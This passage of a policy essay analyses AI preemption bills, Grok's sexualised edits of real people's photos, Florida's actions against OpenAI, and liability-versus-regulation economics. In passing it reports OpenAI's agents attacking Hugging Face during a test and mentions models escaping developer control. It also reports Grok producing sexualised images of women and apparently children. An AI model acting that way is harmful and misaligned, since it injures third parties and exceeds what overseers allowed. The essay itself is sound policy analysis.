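Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI with the intent to produce illegal deepfakes or child abuse material. He also lists Colorado's new law and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. According to Roll Call (2026), a shorter list from Trahan's office includes a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, part of another on watermarks, and the California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced models, which the draft would "federalize".

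Bullock's reading seems safer to plan for, because a list from one sponsor's office would not bind a judge. He admits that no earlier federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how a court would read it. If the sponsors mean only the laws on their list, they could name those laws in the bill.

Because common law remedies are exempt, a jury could hold a developer liable to the man in Fresno for training its model carelessly, and the developer might then change its training. But for three years California's legislature could not tell the developer in advance what careful training requires, so the developer would have to learn its obligations under state law from verdicts.

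### Where the bills stand

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill based on part of the draft (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The sponsors say it would avoid a patchwork of state rules by setting uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance).

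Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading Senate talks in September on a bill with a duty of care. The bill would apply to the most advanced models and let companies challenge blocked releases in federal court. According to Stan, the senators had not published any text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell how many state AI laws the bill would override.

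Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged Congress unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025 the social network X let its users use Grok, an AI system made by X's owner, xAI, to edit any picture posted there. Users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, asking Grok to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothes, and Grok's account posted the edited pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

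Musk first blamed the users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The rule was reasonable for users but did not stop Grok from producing such content on request. On 9 January X restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that it would block Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes.

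Prosecuting the users would also have left large gaps. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures fell outside it. A user could argue that he had only typed a request and that Grok's account had published the result.

Regulators therefore concentrated on the companies:

| Authority | Action in early 2026 | Law | Main question |
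|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Investigation on 14 January, then a demand to stop on 16 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Whether xAI was unlawfully creating the images or helping others to do so |
| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Investigation on 12 January | Online Safety Act | Whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images and removed them quickly |
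| The UK's data protection regulator | Investigation on 3 February | Data protection law | Whether X and xAI had used people's data lawfully and built in safeguards |
| European Commission | Formal proceedings on 26 January | Digital Services Act | Whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features |

None of these authorities needed a law about training AI models. They focused mainly on product design, including who could use the editing tool, which requests it accepted and whether it posted the results automatically. X could change all of these without retraining the model, and changed some within three weeks.

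The European and British laws, however, do more than punish harm. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it. X could break this rule even if no user misused the feature. Because this duty falls on deployers, it is compatible with leaving AI development unregulated, but not with a policy of intervening only after harm occurs.

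Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share material with one another. Ofcom could therefore investigate the pictures on X, but concluded that it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created them, because a person using the app was dealing only with a chatbot. Yet the same model could produce the same picture in either place. In February the government brought into force a new offence of creating intimate images of adults without consent, and promised to extend the Act to more chatbots.

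Under the June draft, California could probably still have acted, because it relied on laws about making and distributing images. Texas might lose its ban on developing a system intended for illegal deepfakes, although it could still ban offering one to the public. That would protect most victims, since a model that nobody uses or distributes harms few people, but the police would have to wait until the builder used or distributed it.

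Under the White House framework, xAI might have had the defence that its users had broken the law and that a state may not penalise a developer for their conduct. California would have had a good answer, because Grok itself had made the pictures and posted them from its own account. A company that only supplied the model to another website would have a much stronger claim to protection.

### Florida's actions against OpenAI

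Florida's dispute with OpenAI began with a user's crime. The man accused of the Florida State University shooting had used ChatGPT beforehand, and in April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Uthmeier said a person who had given the same answers as ChatGPT would be facing a murder charge. Like Paul Ohm's comparison of AI agents to employees, this comparison assumes an intention that Florida would have to prove.

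In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The lawsuit alleges that the company's models harm children and assist users in self-harm and violence, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). By 1 October Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was also trying to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court found them safe. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that more safeguards were in place. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told CBS that Uthmeier has broad standing under the state's consumer-protection statutes.

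Uthmeier also wants a new law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

These actions have different targets. The criminal investigation is about OpenAI's part in one use of ChatGPT. The June lawsuit is mostly about product design, because it concerns how ChatGPT responds to children and to people in danger. The proposed law would also apply to a finished product, but the request to halt development targets models that no Floridian has used yet.

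If a court granted that request, Florida would have more control over development than any state AI statute provides. OpenAI would need a judge's approval before continuing, which is close to the approval process that David Sacks rejected in favour of product liability. Yet Florida is relying on an ordinary consumer-protection law, the kind that use-based regulation depends on.

The June draft would probably not prevent this. It bars state laws that specifically regulate development, and a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices is not such a law, even if a court uses it to restrict development. Florida's legislature could not require a single safety test during training, but its attorney general could still ask a judge to stop the training altogether. Allowing the harsher measure while barring the milder one is poor drafting, at least if the aim is to give developers predictable rules.

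OpenAI is better protected by the ordinary rule that court orders generally have to fit the violation. If ChatGPT gives children dangerous advice, a judge can order OpenAI to verify ages, change its safeguards or withdraw a feature. Stopping work on the next model would not make the current one safer. Judges are also poorly equipped to decide when an AI product is safe in general, as opposed to whether it caused a particular injury. Florida would have a stronger argument for stopping that work if it could show that the training endangered people, as OpenAI's tests endangered Hugging Face.

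The White House framework would affect Florida's other claims more. Its limit on punishing developers for third parties' unlawful conduct would conflict with any claim that penalised OpenAI for the gunman's crime, and with most of Uthmeier's proposed law. Claims about users who harmed themselves would be safer, because they need not involve a crime.

### Four kinds of rule

The cases suggest that two categories, "use" and "development", are not enough. The table sorts state rules into four types and shows how each proposal would probably treat each type. It omits the executive order, which does not sort laws this way.

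| State rule | a16z's roadmap | White House framework | June House draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use, such as cloning a voice without consent | Allowed | Allowed if the act is unlawful without AI, otherwise doubtful | Allowed |
| Duty on a deployer, such as checking consent before cloning a voice | Allowed | Doubtful if it unduly burdens lawful uses | Allowed |
| Product-safety duty, such as making a chatbot refuse to discuss methods of suicide with a child | Probably allowed for children, otherwise unclear | Allowed under general laws or to protect children, otherwise unclear | Allowed if companies can comply after release, otherwise doubtful |
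| Duty during training, such as removing abuse images from training data | Left to Congress | Barred | Barred for three years |

The proposals agree only about duties during training. Their disagreement over product safety matters most, because product safety covers both Grok's images and ChatGPT's answers to children.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* illustrates the difficulty with a chatbot law. If the law regulates how companies offer chatbots to the public, it would probably survive the June draft. If it requires companies to change how they train, fine-tune or test a model before release, it is harder to tell whether the law regulates use or development. Many existing laws impose both kinds of duty.

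Suppose a state requires that chatbots never encourage a child to hide suicidal thoughts from his parents. One company complies by adding a filter that checks each answer before the child sees it. Another finds that its filter misses too much and has to retrain the model. The same law has led the first company to make a change after release and the second to change its development. Under the test Bullock expects, the law would be in danger if companies could realistically comply only by changing their training.

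The validity of a child safety law could therefore depend on how well filters work. A judge would have to weigh conflicting testimony from engineers, and the answer might change within a year. Companies would also have a reason to argue that filters do not work, even though they advertise them to parents as safeguards.

The draft's definition of development can also cover work by small businesses. If the voice company fine-tunes its rented speech model to handle Scottish accents, that may count as development. A state could still require the company to check consent, but it might not be able to require the company to test the altered model before launch.

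Congress could reduce these problems by classifying a rule by what it requires rather than by how a company complies. States could then regulate what any product offered to their residents does, for example by requiring that it not undress real people in photographs, but they could not prescribe its training data or methods. Developers would object that fifty states could require fifty different results, and that some of those requirements would force them to retrain their models. Complying would have a real cost, but companies that sell one product in fifty states usually bear costs of this kind.

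### The attorneys general and the patchwork

On 24 September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to regulate AI development immediately. They wrote that recent incidents showed a danger to Americans and a possible threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They wanted a law that would make companies develop AI at a deliberate pace, with safety and transparency built in (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison added that Congress must not preempt state AI regulation and must let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

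The letter matters because these officials enforce the consumer-protection laws that use-based regulation relies on. If existing law gave them everything they needed, they would have little reason to ask for rules on development. Their interest in keeping their own powers may explain the demand about preemption, but it does not explain why they want Congress to regulate developers.

They agree with a16z that Congress should take the lead on development but disagree about whether states should then withdraw. The June draft offers a partial compromise, since it would let state attorneys general receive reports of serious incidents and seek court orders against developers that broke the federal rules.

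The main argument against letting the states continue is that fifty sets of rules would burden small developers most. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). She said such a patchwork would make it harder for American companies to compete with China and do little for consumers. Perault extends his point about startups' lack of lawyers and engineers to state laws, and adds that users may turn to Chinese models if American developers slow down.

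This argument is sound when state laws contradict one another or apply to companies of every size. California's law on summarising training data, for example, has no exemption for small developers. The argument is much weaker for the state laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on very large companies, and Bullock describes the transparency rules in those two laws and the Illinois law as substantially identical. These laws place little burden on a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model.

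Congress could protect startups more directly by exempting small developers from state rules on development, or by overriding only rules that conflict with a federal one. The June draft would instead suspend state laws on development for companies of every size, including OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford the lawyers. It would also block future state laws. Bullock considers this the draft's most serious fault, because more capable models may create dangers between 2027 and 2029 that Congress is too slow to address.

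## Harms that punishment afterwards does not prevent

The June draft would suspend state laws that bind developers before their models hurt anyone. Supporters of such laws argue that some harms are too large to leave to prosecutors and courts, because by the time a case begins nobody can undo the damage and no company can pay for it. This is a strong objection to relying on use-based regulation alone, but it applies to some harms much more than others. A comparison by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, helps identify which.

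### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for the harm they cause with imposing safety rules in advance. He based the choice on four factors, which are whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk, whether that party could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability is appropriate for typical accidents, while safety rules are needed for serious hazards to health or the environment.

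The table applies the factors to the voice-clone case and to a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

| Factor | Voice-clone fraud | Frontier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The caller knows what he is planning, and no regulator does | The developer knows more than the government, but nobody understands the worst risks well |
| Ability to pay | Often poor, though the state can imprison him | Very poor once the damage exceeds the company's assets |
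| Chance of a case | Low unless investigators find him | High if the developer's role is obvious, low if the harm is hard to trace |
| Running costs | Courts deal only with the frauds that people report, while vetting every use would be very expensive | Inspectors would have only a handful of companies to check |

For fraud, the factors mostly favour punishment afterwards. The difficulty is finding the caller, and a cheap rule, such as requiring voice-cloning companies to check consent, can help with that. For a catastrophe, the wrongdoer's limited ability to pay and the running costs favour rules in advance.

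It is less clear whether knowledge favours liability or regulation. A company that understands its product better than any official can usually choose precautions better too, which favours liability. But Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, points out that much of the necessary knowledge about frontier models does not exist yet, and that society depends on the developers to produce it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that liability gives them a reason not to investigate. A test that reveals a danger can become evidence that the company knew about it, and may expose the company to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. A company can also use its tests to show that it was careful, so liability gives it some reason to test as well. A law could require the tests instead of leaving that decision to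 the company.

### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a small company's model has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and a $500,000 safeguard would eliminate the risk. The expected harm is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so the safeguard is worth twice its price. But the company can lose no more than its $20 million in assets. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, which is $300,000 less than the safeguard costs.

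Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this into a formula. A company chooses the spending on care, x, that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is what the company spends, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The chance that a victim sues is q, the harm is h, and the company's assets are y. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. It would be best for society if the company minimised x + p(x) × h, which counts all the harm. The company has the right incentive only if a lawsuit is certain and its assets cover the harm.

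In the example, the company would need at least $50 million in assets before the safeguard paid for itself. A company with the full $100 million would still skip it if the chance of a lawsuit were only 40%, because it would expect to pay $400,000, which is less than the safeguard costs.

Replacing strict liability with negligence would not give the small company enough reason to buy the safeguard. Buying it would let the company avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care, but avoiding liability is worth only $200,000 to it.

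Large developers have far more money, but their models can do far more damage. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the expected harm, first for society and then for the developer if it is strictly liable.

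| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is best for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two stricter programmes, because a careful company may escape liability. On these numbers, the rule would give the developer a reason to adopt the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million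 it faces with the basic programme. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would be better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

Companies consider more than money. Executives would have to live through a catastrophe too, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that bad publicity from a lawsuit can deter companies more than the damages. Negligence law is also useful for harms short of catastrophe. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that it can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

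Liability can make a company more reckless when it is close to bankruptcy. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may have years before a court orders it to pay. In that time, it might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it could not pay for another disaster anyway. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Even a developer that could pay compensation could not undo every harm. Curl and Rozenshtein say that prevention is more valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too quickly for anyone to respond. They add that waiting until harm occurs burdens victims, who suffer first and then have to seek compensation, while developers initially pay the cost of complying with advance rules.

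### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for some harms by AI agents, thinks better liability rules could deal with much of this problem. *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with him, presents liability as perhaps the best tool for influencing developers' decisions. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a catastrophic risk, courts charge the developer for that risk while the company can still pay.

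Suppose a flaw in an AI agent gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its developer has $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million because it can't pay more than it has. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first, in which the agent steals $2 million from a bank before somebody stops it. If the court adds $9.5 billion in punitive damages for that theft, the amount the developer expects to pay rises by $950 million, to the full $1 billion. The developer then has a reason to fix the flaw before releasing the agent.

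The idea addresses the inability to pay, but it would be hard to carry out. The award would be 4,750 times the bank's loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than about nine times the compensation would be constitutional. It has sometimes allowed larger awards when the defendant might have caused much more harm, and in 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. Even so, nearly $10 billion for a $2 million theft would go far beyond that. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, a condition that Weil would drop.

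The jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $950 million, and no accident records exist to show which figure is correct. The method also fails if the catastrophe happens before any near miss, or if the near miss happens inside the company and leaves nobody who could sue.

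It would also give developers more reason to hide near misses. To counter this, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose an incident, or had not hired independent evaluators. He also suggests that they could make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable rival used. These are sensible improvements, but he doubts they would be enough.

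Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about strict liability. Weil argues that negligence law is useless when a model does something that no known precaution could have prevented, because a court cannot name a step the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He seems right about the law, though a court would usually find the release negligent only after the model had hurt someone.

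Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about whether liability is enough to regulate AI. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that direct rules might be premature. In 2026, after defending negligence law at length, he concluded that advance regulation was "urgently required" because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to appear. His change of mind is some evidence that liability has limits, since he still thinks courts can handle most other AI harms.

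### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require the small company to carry insurance for the full $100 million. If the 1% risk is annual and the insurer can check for the safeguard, the insurer will charge about $1 million a year to a company without it and almost nothing to a company with it. The company will then buy the safeguard, because this cuts its premium by about twice what the safeguard costs.

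If the insurer cannot tell which company has the safeguard, it has to charge both the same. The safeguard then saves the company nothing, and because the insurer would pay for any accident, the company no longer risks even its own $20 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that compulsory insurance improves safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and can make it worse when they cannot. The alternative is to require a minimum level of assets, in this example $50 million, but that would shut out the small company even if its product did far more good than harm.

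Insurers could probably check whether a shop's chatbot has a filter, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a new frontier model might escape its developer's control. They also have no past claims to base a price on, and no insurer could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Operators of large American reactors must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, bringing the total cover to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at roughly that amount. The plants still need licences and inspections, so insurance has not replaced safety rules.

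### From a 2023 proposal to state law

A safety rule can influence a company that liability does not, because the penalty applies even if no accident happens. Suppose a law requires the $500,000 safeguard and sets a $1 million fine for leaving it out. The small company would save $300,000 by breaking the law, so it has a reason to comply if it thinks inspectors have more than a 30% chance of catching it.

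Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for rules of this kind in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They identified three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model. And capabilities spread quickly, because others can copy, steal or rebuild a model.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed safety standards and powers to enforce them, possibly including licences. It also proposed registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building. Developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model and keep monitoring it afterwards. Some co-authors worked for companies the rules would govern, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

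In 2023 this argument was largely about future models. By 2026 Ramakrishnan could cite Anthropic's report that one of its models had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That is much better evidence of dangerous capabilities, but it does not show that licensing is the right response.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopts the milder parts of the 2023 proposal. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and protect employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each violation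 carries a fine of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Curl and Rozenshtein think the two laws are beginning to work as a national standard.

Both laws cover some of the behaviour that criminal law misses. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A developer therefore has to plan for an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not anyone intended it. But neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. SB 53 also largely lets each company decide what level of safety is enough, so a company could comply by publishing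 a weak plan and following it.

Reporting duties also affect the chance of a lawsuit, since victims cannot sue over an incident nobody has disclosed. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that uncertainty about what the duty covers is weakening it, and recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

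In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that, unlike SB 53, would let officials overrule a company before it had harmed anyone. The rules would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

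David Sacks had already dismissed Amodei's regulatory ideas in August as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but regulators in older industries know much about what makes an aircraft or a medicine safe. Nobody has equally reliable tests for frontier models, so an AI regulator could delay a safe model or approve a dangerous one. This gap in knowledge is a better reason to start with required testing and disclosure than to do nothing.

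### Open models and offenders abroad

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. A user can then remove the safeguards, and no company keeps a log of his prompts. The threat of punishment does little to deter a user in a country that will not cooperate with American police, and even less to deter someone who plans to release a disease and expects to die.

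This is a serious gap in use-based regulation, but it is hard to close with rules on development too. California can fine a company that does business there, but it has little power over a laboratory in China that gives its model away. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months. If Clark is right, American rules cannot keep those abilities from criminals for long.

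The rules could still give potential targets time to prepare. If a dangerous ability appears first in a model from a company that has to test and report, software makers and hospitals can fix their weak points before a free version arrives. This works only if the American model is ahead and its developer does not publish the weights at once.

Open models also help defenders. Ramakrishnan points out that a model able to find security flaws may help more people fix software than attack it, and that strict liability ignores this benefit. He calls the balance between attack and defence an open empirical question. The balance may well differ between hacking and biological weapons, because a software company can release a fix overnight, while a vaccine takes months.

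### Where the hammer analogy holds

Matt Perault's comparison of AI to a hammer fits most of what people currently do wrong with AI. The caller used a voice tool that honest customers use every day, and no test of the model would have revealed his plan. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly compare AI to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds with it. For fraud, harassment and discrimination, punishing the user or correcting the deployer's product usually makes more sense than restricting the model.

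The comparison with a hammer fails when a model gives an offender an ability he lacks, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. A model can also continue to act after its user stops directing it. A flaw in one model can affect every business that uses it, whereas one hammer injures a few people at most.

Perault's firm, a16z, has another reply. Its *A guide to crafting a liability regime* argues that liability should be proportionate to the harm and should not fall on people who are not primarily responsible for it. Otherwise, the guide argues, founders will build fewer useful things, because they will face crippling fines or prison for what strangers do with a general-purpose tool. This is a reasonable objection to prosecuting the voice company's founder because of one caller. It also counts against Weil's $9.5 billion award for a $2 million theft. But in the example of the small company,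 liability is too small, because the company cannot pay proportionate damages. If a16z rejects very large awards for near misses, its case against setting rules in advance becomes weaker for catastrophic risks.

### The demand for evidence of marginal risk

Opponents of restrictions often ask how much danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older software. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), proposes a way to assess it. An analyst should describe the threat, the risk that existed before the model, and the defences already in place. The analyst should then present evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of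 open models often omitted some of these steps.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, tested whether chatbots helped people plan such attacks. Teams planned an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. A law that assumed the chatbots of that time made such attacks much easier would have lacked good evidence.

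The demand is fair, and regulators should have to meet it before they ban or delay a model. But the results go out of date quickly, and the RAND teams used chatbots from 2023. If each new model is compared only with the one before, ten in a row can pass the test by adding a little danger each, while the total grows a great deal. Somebody also has to run the experiments. Requiring developers to measure marginal risk and publish the results would be a form of development regulation that gives both sides the evidence they ask for.

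### Defences downstream

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to relying mainly on the model to prevent harm. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they give the example of a phishing email meant to steal a password. A model asked to write a polite message from a bank has no way to check whether the user works there. The attacker still has to send the email, get it past a spam filter and persuade the victim to click a link. Defences at those points work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

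Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which recommends making society more resilient instead of trying to limit who has powerful AI. They argue that restricting access would need worldwide enforcement and would concentrate power in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everybody. They also want governments to gather better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

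The argument for strengthening defences is persuasive for fraud. A bank that delays unusual transfers protects customers whether a scammer clones a relative's voice with AI or imitates it himself. Strengthening defences is also the best answer to open models, because patching a computer protects it equally against attacks that use Chinese and American models. Some defences against biological attacks work the same way, such as having companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for.

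Downstream defences are weaker when the defender has no time or money. A small hospital may take months to install a security update, and a model that finds thousands of flaws at once could overwhelm the people who write the updates. A spam filter would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which began their attack inside the company's own test. Checks on how developers run such tests would be closer to the source of the danger. Early reports from developers would also help defenders prepare, so downstream defences and checks on developers are easier to combine than their supporters suggest.

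### Protecting large companies

If safety rules burden startups most, as a16z complains, established companies may welcome them as a way to keep out competitors. That is a reason to examine Amodei's proposal carefully.

The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 largely meets this objection, but it exempts the developers on whom liability works worst, because small companies are the least able to pay for a disaster. This gap is tolerable while training a frontier model costs more than a small company can raise. If that cost keeps falling, legislators would do better to base the most important duties on what a model can do and to help small developers pay for the tests.

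### Liability together with regulation

In September 2026 Sacks promoted an interview in which the investor Joe Lonsdale called for holding AI companies liable and attacked regulation. Marcus responded that companies should face both liability and regulation. He quoted the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who told Sacks that relying on liability presumes Congress can pass new AI laws or somebody can work out how to apply the current ones. Marcus also said that liability is pointless without the right regulation, which is an exaggeration, because the man with the injured hand in Fresno can sue for negligence without any AI statute.

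Shavell's 1983 model supports the more moderate version of the argument. A regulator who cannot see each company's circumstances must set one standard for all. If every developer had to buy the $500,000 safeguard, a company with a 1% chance of causing $10 million in harm would spend $500,000 to prevent an expected loss of $100,000. The same standard might be far too low for a company with a more dangerous model. If companies are also liable for harm, the regulator can set a lower standard, because companies that pose larger risks have a reason to exceed it.

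In the model, combining regulation with liability is usually better than using either alone, except when a company could pay only a small fraction of the harm or would almost certainly escape a lawsuit. Liability then gives companies too little reason to exceed the legal minimum, so the regulator has to set the standard as high as if lawsuits did not exist. Most AI products don't fall under these exceptions, so light rules backed by lawsuits should be enough for them. An AI system that could cause $1 trillion in harm does, and needs the stricter standard.
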